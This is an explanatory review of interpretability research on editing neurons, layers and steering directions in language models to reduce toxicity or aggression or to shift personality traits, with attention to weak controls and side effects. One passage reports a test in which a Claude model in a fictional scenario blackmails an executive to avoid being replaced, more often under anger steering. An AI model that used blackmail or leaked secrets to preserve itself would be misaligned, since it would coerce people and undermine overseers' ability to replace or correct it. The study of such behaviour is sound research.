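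SEDATE changed performance on other ordinary tasks very little, and six of the seven models scored exactly the same on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. This is good for users, but it is little evidence that the neurons are specific to aggression. SEDATE edits nothing when the signal is low, so identical scores suggest that it never intervened during arithmetic. Nobody knows how well the models would do arithmetic with the core neurons damped, which a test of specificity would need to measure.

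### Damping toxicity neurons at all times

Before SEDATE, Suau and colleagues tried a permanent edit. Their method, AurA, weakens each neuron according to how well it separates toxic from non-toxic sentences. For every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, it multiplies the neuron's output by:

factor = 2 × (1 − AUROC)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, keeps 90% of its output. One with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps 50%, and one with 0.95 keeps 10%. These factors are fixed, so a developer can build them into the weights, and the edited model runs as fast as the original. However, the edit also applies when the model answers unrelated requests, such as those for recipes or tax advice.

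Suau and colleagues compared AurA with masking. For masking, they tried different numbers of neurons in each model and reported the one that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2. The models continued the openings of sentences from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Model | Toxicity before | After AurA | After masking | Perplexity before | After AurA | After masking |
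|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

Unlike Lee and colleagues' models, these models write toxic text often enough for an edit to reduce it. The experiment therefore tests whether the neurons are necessary for toxic output, and masking them lowered toxicity in every model. Masking worked best in Llama-2 and Mistral, the two models with gated units, where it reduced toxicity more than AurA did. In Llama-2 it also lowered the average score on five common-sense benchmarks by about 4 points, while AurA left that score unchanged.

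As a control, Suau and colleagues also halved the outputs of five random sets of neurons in MPT-7B. Perplexity rose and toxicity barely changed. They don't describe matching the sets by layer, and they used only one model, but SEDATE has no comparable test. Together with the masking results, this control is fairly good evidence that some of the selected neurons help produce toxic language.

In the same experiments, masking more than about 2,000 neurons in MPT-7B raised perplexity and began to increase toxicity. Masking every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity above 1,000. Lee and colleagues masked at least 4,588 neurons whenever they edited all of Llama's layers. The two studies count neurons differently, but such a large edit could increase aggression by damaging the model, even if the masked neurons had been producing aggression.

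AurA was less effective when the opening of a sentence was already toxic, which is when a safeguard is most needed. In Falcon-7B, it cut toxicity to less than a third after harmless openings (from 0.286 to 0.087), but only from 0.737 to 0.522 after toxic ones. On an instruction-tuned Falcon model, AurA roughly halved toxicity on average when a hostile instruction came first, but it failed against some instructions that told the model to be unethical or foolish. Suau and colleagues suggest that the insulting Wikipedia comments they used to select neurons don't cover those ideas. An edit aimed at rude language can't be relied on to stop a model from helping with something harmful.

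#### When a safer answer is just a shorter one

A low rate of harmful answers can hide a side effect that has little to do with harm. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They compared finding the neurons from text alone with finding them from images and text together, and tested each method on 313 harmful requests.

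Both edits brought the harmful rate down to 6%, so that measure alone doesn't distinguish them. But the edit to the neurons from text alone made the model much more likely to stop writing early, and a truncated answer has less room for harmful content. With that edit, 161 of the 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with three for the other edit. The text-only version also kept 78.7% of the model's original score on a general test of image understanding, against 92.9% for the other.

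### Editing the layers where toxicity seems to be

Beniwal and Singh worked with whole layers, and the layers they identified depended on the model. For example, comparing activations led them to the later attention layers in Gemma-2B but to the later feed-forward layers in Phi-2. Anyone using such an edit would have to search each new model from scratch.

One of their methods edits the weights directly. It changes the matrix W that produces a block's output:

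new W = W − α(δkᵀ) ÷ ‖k‖²

Here k is the average input to the matrix on toxic text, δ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input h, the edit subtracts δ in proportion to k · h. Beniwal and Singh argue that this corrects toxic text without changing neutral text, because a neutral input would be at right angles to k.

The edit seems unlikely to affect only toxic text. The toxic and neutral sentences in ParaDetox differ by only a few words, so their average inputs probably point in similar directions. If the two averages had the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, neutral text would receive 90% of the correction intended for toxic text. The edit would then behave almost like adding a constant vector regardless of the text.

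In TinyLlama, editing ten feed-forward layers at a strength of 2 lowered the share of answers that the PolyGuard classifier labelled unsafe from 44.6% to 29.8% and raised perplexity from 17.6 to 19.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing five layers at a strength of 5 lowered the share from 37.8% to 32.2%. These are useful reductions, though Beniwal and Singh did not test random layers or directions for comparison.

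Editing ten layers at a strength of 20 left both Llama and Gemma unable to produce coherent text. Llama's perplexity reached 9,297, and its unsafe answers fell to zero because PolyGuard classified none of the nonsense as harmful. Gemma's perplexity reached 1,745, but its rate of unsafe answers rose by 21 points, so a safety classifier can apparently label incoherent text as either safe or unsafe.

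The classifiers also disagreed about readable text. Llama Guard classified 2.2% of the unedited Llama's answers as unsafe, compared with PolyGuard's 37.8%. After Beniwal and Singh edited only the attention layers, Llama Guard showed an improvement, while PolyGuard showed the rises of 4.6 and 3.6 points that they attribute to refusals. The smaller rise could be partly chance, because PolyGuard's figure for the same unedited Llama model was 37.8% in one run and 39.8% in another.

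Their other method scales down the outputs of selected layers while the model runs, and they report that this has little effect on language quality. The perplexity measurements behind this claim are very noisy. Each test first measures the unedited model's perplexity, which should be about the same every time, but for Gemma on ParaDetox it ranged from 7.7 to 32.5. Only large changes in perplexity, such as a rise from 13 to 135 in Llama, can be interpreted with any confidence.

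### Personality neurons and what they cost

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, of which agreeableness is closest to the opposite of aggression. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited neurons to raise or lower each trait. Low agreeableness is mostly a matter of tone, so this work avoids the refusals that complicate tests with violent requests.

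The NPTI method gives a model a description of an agreeable or disagreeable person and has it answer thousands of everyday questions in that role. It selects every neuron whose firing rate differs by more than 10 percentage points between the two roles. A neuron that fires on 90% of tokens in one role and 30% in the other is selected, but one with rates of 0.03% and 0.002% is not, so the rule does not favour rarely firing neurons as AAPE does.

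To make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more agreeable, NPTI raises the activations of about 21,000 "agreeable" neurons and switches off any positive activation in about 21,000 "disagreeable" ones. It does the reverse to make the model less agreeable. In total, it edits about 9% of the model's neurons.

A language model then rated the answers from 1 to 5 in each direction, and Deng and colleagues added the two ratings. The maximum total is 10, and an unedited model scores about 6 because a higher rating in one direction means a lower one in the other. NPTI's neuron edits scored 9.92 on neuroticism, against 7.18 for a prompt that described the desired personality in a single adjective. On agreeableness, the trait nearest to aggression, the edits did no better than the prompt, scoring 9.64 against 9.72. In Mistral-7B, they did worse on agreeableness, scoring 7.43 against 8.46.

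#### How many of the neurons matter

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, suspected that many of these neurons have nothing to do with personality, and that editing them harms the model for no benefit. Their method changes only 1,407 neurons for agreeableness, about a thirtieth as many as NPTI.

DPN-LE compares each neuron's average activation in two roles, measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. It selects a neuron if the difference between the two averages is among the largest 0.5% in its layer and is at least 0.8 times the neuron's usual spread (a Cohen's d of at least 0.8). The edit then adds a multiple of this difference to the neuron's activation, or subtracts it.

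The second test removes few of the neurons that pass the first, no more than about 4% in the two cases that Zheng and colleagues show. In layer 12 of Llama, 21% of all neurons pass the second test for agreeableness and 41% pass it for openness. DPN-LE therefore picks the neurons with the biggest differences, which may partly be those with the biggest activations, and calling them exclusive to a trait goes too far.

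The results for agreeableness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct show why it matters how strong an edit is:

| Method | Neurons edited | Agreeableness (out of 10) | Fluency (out of 10) | GSM8K, made more agreeable (points) | GSM8K, made less agreeable (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, measured by Deng and colleagues | about 42,000 | 9.64 | 9.72 | −1.1 | −3.2 |
| NPTI, rerun by Zheng and colleagues | about 42,000 | not measured again | not measured again | −15.1 | −33.2 |
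| DPN-LE at strength 0.8 | 1,407 | 7.76 | 9.89 | −5.8 | +1.1 |
| DPN-LE at strengths 1.2 and 1.5 | 1,407 | 9.47 | 8.98 | not reported | not reported |

Zheng and colleagues use different edits to support their claims that DPN-LE nearly matches NPTI's control of personality and that it preserves much more of the model's ability. The agreeableness score of 9.47 comes from the stronger edits. The small losses in arithmetic come from the weaker one, which moved agreeableness only about half as far from the starting point of 6 as NPTI did. A fair comparison would measure arithmetic at edit strengths that give both methods the same agreeableness score.

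The size of NPTI's side effects is also in doubt. For low agreeableness, the loss in arithmetic was ten times as large in the rerun as in the original study, with the same model and edit strength. Zheng and colleagues don't discuss the difference. The two groups may have set up the arithmetic test or implemented the edit differently. Until someone finds the cause, we can't tell whether NPTI harms arithmetic slightly or severely.

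Even if editing fewer neurons is enough to change a trait, the others may still contribute to it. Zheng and colleagues held the edit strength at 1.0 and varied the share of neurons edited in each layer. Agreeableness rose with the share, from 6.82 at 0.1% to 8.28 at 0.5%, 8.62 at 1% and 9.00 at 3%. Fluency fell slightly, from 9.76 at 0.5% to 9.42 at 3%. The trait therefore seems more likely to be spread over many neurons, some with larger effects than others, than confined to a small dedicated set. Neither study tested random neurons, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depends on which neurons were selected.

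#### Damage or playing the part

Zheng and colleagues attribute losses in arithmetic to neurons that serve both personality and reasoning. Such polysemantic neurons probably exist, but the personality a model takes on can also lower its test scores. Deng and colleagues read the answers and found that a model edited to be neurotic became anxious and unsure of its explanations, and its score on a test of everyday knowledge fell by 7 points. A model edited to be conscientious explained its answers in more detail and improved slightly on every test.

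Selecting neurons more carefully could avoid the loss if it comes from damage to shared neurons, but not if it comes from the new personality. Giving the model the same personality with a prompt and running the same tests would help to tell these explanations apart, because a prompt leaves every neuron working normally. Neither study reports doing this.

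## Single neurons or directions as the unit of behaviour

Zheng and colleagues suspect that some neurons serve both personality and arithmetic. Any edit to such a neuron that changes one will also affect the other. For years, many researchers thought most neurons were polysemantic in this way and turned to combinations of neurons instead. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that view argued that it was wrong.

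### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to this idea, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Two neurons can hold three concepts like this:

| Text about | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0 | 1 |
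| Threats | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Cricket | −0.87 | −0.5 |

Each row is a direction. Later layers can score how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. A threat scores 1 for threats and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. If negative scores are set to zero, only the score for threats remains.

Superposition causes interference between concepts. If a text contains both a threat and a recipe, each scores 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts appear together, their activations cancel out and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear together.

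The example also shows how much the unit of an edit matters:

- Masking neuron 1 gives threats and cricket the same pattern, so later layers can't tell them apart.
- Removing the threat direction from every text gets rid of threats, but lowers the scores for recipes and cricket from 1 to 0.75.
- Removing the threat direction only when the threat score is positive gets rid of threats and leaves texts about recipes or cricket alone.

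*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition. Some neurons may respond to a combination of conditions, such as a threat addressed to the reader, and could look inconsistent to someone who tests each condition separately.

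### The dispute over how many neurons have one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate poles. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition, a neuron in the early image model InceptionV1 that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years people took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. It also fires on fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

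Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

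#### What the 90% figure measures

A network can rely on superposition even if most of its neurons' poles respond to only one concept. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 responds to threats on its positive side and cricket on its negative side. Neuron 2 responds to recipes on its positive side and two concepts on its negative side. Three of the four poles therefore respond to one concept each, although each neuron responds to at least two and the network relies on superposition. A high share of single-concept poles also doesn't mean that masking is precise, because masking a neuron switches off both poles.

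The essay contrasts the 90% with an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. That project used a much stricter test. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and only 5,203 of about 307,000 explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation. A neuron with one main function could easily fail this test if its explanation was poor or didn't predict how strongly it fired. The newsletter thezvi also points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

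A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The 95% interval for that sample size is about 66% to 74%, so sampling error affects the estimate much less than the decision about what counts as one meaning.

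IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main objection is that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata concedes part of this in a footnote. The percentage depends on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what he counts as one thing, and he warns against treating it as precise. When he looked more closely at strong activations in some small samples, closer to 97% of neurons seemed not to be arbitrary mixtures, though such neurons can still have several functions.

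*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* helps explain why the two sides can disagree about the same neurons. Researchers call a unit monosemantic, or single in meaning, if it meets any of several criteria. It might fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

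For editing, it matters little whether a neuron's functions are related. Suppose a neuron first learned to detect insults, then began responding to football rivalries and finally to news about stadiums. Even if these count as one function with offshoots, masking the neuron to reduce insults could still make the model worse at stadium news.

#### What the follow-up studies found

Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. They grouped each neuron's firings by the other neurons it interacted with, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

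In a separate experiment, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each token, and the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. If this also holds for the models that Lee and colleagues tested, most of the activations that AAPE counts as firing may hardly affect the output.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model given the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test for a label such as "threats", because random text contains little that could be mistaken for a threat. A harder test would compare threats with crime reports, swearing between friends and angry complaints that threaten nobody.

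*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the sparsity test from one model to 23, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times higher in the largest. Tracing a hostile reply neuron by neuron would therefore be more work in a larger model, even if each neuron were easy to understand.

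Cammarata's view also casts doubt on the label "aggression neuron". In passages that thezvi quotes, he says that neurons for a feeling or social cue are among the most common he has found. One tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative. He calls "deception" a useful starting point, but expects deceptive behaviour to depend on more fine-grained parts. Aggression could well be similar. A model might have separate neurons for grudges, taunts and ultimatums, and AAPE would put them in one set because they all fire more on hostile text than friendly text.

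### Why a neuron with one meaning need not control a behaviour

Researchers usually label a neuron by the text that makes it fire, which can be very different from what the neuron adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, even though its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention John.

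An aggression neuron could have the opposite problem, firing only on threats but adding words such as "sorry" and "can't" to the output.

Even a neuron whose output has a clear meaning may be too weak to control the model's answer. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, which supports Cammarata's view. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

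Suppose a model's score for refusing is 3 points higher than its score for complying, and each of 40 neurons associated with hostility can add 0.1 points to the score for complying. Activating one neuron reduces the gap to 2.9, so the model still refuses, but activating all 40 adds 4 points and the model complies. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

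Redundancy and diffuse changes, like those DPO makes, add to this difficulty. A complete list of clearly labelled neurons would make both easier to study, but it wouldn't make it possible to turn a behaviour on or off by editing any one of those neurons.

Nanda is also concerned about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times gives his deliberately odd example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would hint at the plan. Similarly, a search for hostile meanings would miss a neuron for someone's home address and another for their daily routine, which are harmless on their own but together could help a model plan an ambush.

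### Pushing every neuron in turn

A researcher can avoid choosing neurons by testing all of them. In one exhaustive sweep, researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. This produced 884,736 replies:

| Reply | Number | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| The model says it is someone or something other than an AI | 34,220 | 3.9% |
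| The reply is off-topic | 35,074 | 4.0% |
| The model is still an assistant, but a changed one with a weirdness rating of 6 or more | 8,827 | 1.0% |

A sweep's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a selection rule. AAPE can find only neurons that fire differently on its two corpora, so it would miss a neuron that makes a model hostile but fires equally on both. A sweep would find that neuron if the neuron has an effect on its own.

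A sweep also gives a base rate, which the experiments on aggression neurons lack. Based on the sweep, about four of 100 random pushes would be expected to give the model a new identity. If a rule for finding identity neurons led to ten new identities in 100 pushes, it would be better than random selection, because ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But most of the neurons it chose would still not have given the model a new identity.

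Researchers who test every neuron may still be tempted to pick out the most striking replies, and with 884,736 neurons, some replies will be memorable even if the effects on them are arbitrary. Changing the activation of one neuron at a time also misses any behaviour that needs several neurons, and a large change may produce an effect that the neuron never has in normal use.

The sweep doesn't show how many neurons make the model hostile. Its categories describe whether the model takes on another persona, changes as an assistant, goes off-topic, answers normally or becomes incoherent, and none of them measures hostility. Some of the replies are hateful or violent, but the published totals don't count them separately. The prompt "Who are you?" also gives a model little reason to be aggressive, so even a count of hostile replies would be hard to compare with results from questions about revenge.

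A similar sweep for aggression in Llama-3.1-8B would require about 69 million answers, since each of the model's 458,752 neurons would be pushed in both directions and tested on Lee and colleagues' 75 questions. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would require only 150,000 answers and would give a reasonable estimate of how often pushing an arbitrary neuron makes the model more aggressive. Single neurons can reportedly affect refusal as well, so the answers would need separate labels for refusal, compliance and a hostile tone.

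### Directions for anger

Researchers who work with directions don't have to decide which neurons matter. If anger is spread over thousands of neurons, a steering vector calculated from angry and calm text can include all of them.

In an early example from 2023, Turner and colleagues made an "Anger − Calm" vector by subtracting GPT-2 XL's internal states on "Calm" from those on "Anger". Adding it made the model's text angry. A random vector of the same size changed next-token probabilities more but didn't have the same effect on tone, so the anger vector's effect depended on its direction and not just its size.

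In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more realistic test with emotion vectors in one of its Claude models. The model was in a fictional situation where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Moderate steering towards "Angry" made blackmail more common. With strong steering, the model tended to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

Under strong anger, the model became less strategic but was still hostile, so counting only blackmail would wrongly suggest that the anger had made it safer. Lee and colleagues' scores could hide a similar change in the form of a model's aggression.

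The experiment also measured blackmail, which a test of tone could miss because blackmail can be polite. A direction derived from an emotion can therefore affect what a model does as well as how it sounds. As with forced activation, this doesn't show that anger causes blackmail in the unedited model.

### Why directions also need random controls

Steering along a direction does not necessarily cause fewer side effects than editing a set of neurons. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that even random directions can raise compliance with harmful requests, so an anger vector that raises it might do no more than a random vector would. A fair control tests many random vectors of the same length in the same layer to measure the effect of an arbitrary change.

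Random vectors are still a fairly weak control. The residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction typically differs from zero by about 0.016 (1/√4096). A random vector will therefore almost never overlap much with the refusal direction, but a vector made from real text can do so by accident, as the earlier results from steering a Qwen model towards "self-awareness" suggest.

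A stricter control would use vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as "joy − boredom" or "formal − informal". If these raised aggression as much as "Anger − Calm", the effect would have little to do with anger. Another control would mix the angry and calm texts, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the difference. Testing the resulting vector at the same length as "Anger − Calm" would show how much of the effect comes from the kind of text used rather than the contrast between anger and calm.

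Controls are just as important for deciding what a direction means. People often label a direction by reading the texts that score highest on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2021 study that found coherent patterns in such texts about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. If the top 20 texts for a direction are all furious letters, the pattern may come from the collection of texts rather than from anything the model learned. The same problem applies to neuron labels, including those in Cammarata's audit. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues includes baselines with random directions.

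### Neurons, directions and learned features compared

The other main alternative to using neurons is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find better units. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each of the model's internal states from a few of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early experiment in which researchers used about 2,000 to 100,000 features to represent a model with 512 neurons.

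In the two-neuron example, a perfect sparse autoencoder would learn the three concepts as separate features. Removing the threat feature would then have an effect only when a threat is present, like the last edit in the list. Learned features are attractive mainly because removing one is more precise than masking a neuron or removing a direction from every text.

In practice, different teams found different features in the same model, and features that looked clear turned out to be vague, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains. For example, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion. A feature labelled "aggression" could be just as misleading. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines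 on AxBench, a benchmark for steering.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders. If so, researchers can trace a behaviour through the model's own neurons without needing more units than they would with features, and without the errors that the autoencoder introduces.

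| Unit | How researchers get it | Stability | Control over behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | It is already part of the model | The neuron itself stays the same, but different rules select different neurons | One neuron is often too weak, and large sets have side effects |
| Direction | From the difference between two sets of texts | Depends on the texts and the layer | Can be strong, but may also affect refusal |
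| Learned feature | By training a second network | Different teams find different features | Worse than simple baselines on AxBench |

Neurons and directions are less distinct than they appear in the table. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. The edit uses the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream as a steering vector, so neurons provide directions without training or labelled examples. The result doesn't show that a neuron has the same influence when it fires normally, because a steering vector can be much stronger and can act on tokens where the neuron would be inactive.

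The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A safeguard such as SEDATE might therefore work better with a trained classifier as its detector, even if it still edited neurons.

Nobody seems to have compared neurons, directions and features on aggression under equal conditions. Researchers could derive all three from the same matched texts, then adjust each edit until it caused the same rise in perplexity. They could then compare how much each edit changed hostile tone, harmful compliance and refusal on new questions, using random neurons, directions and features as controls.
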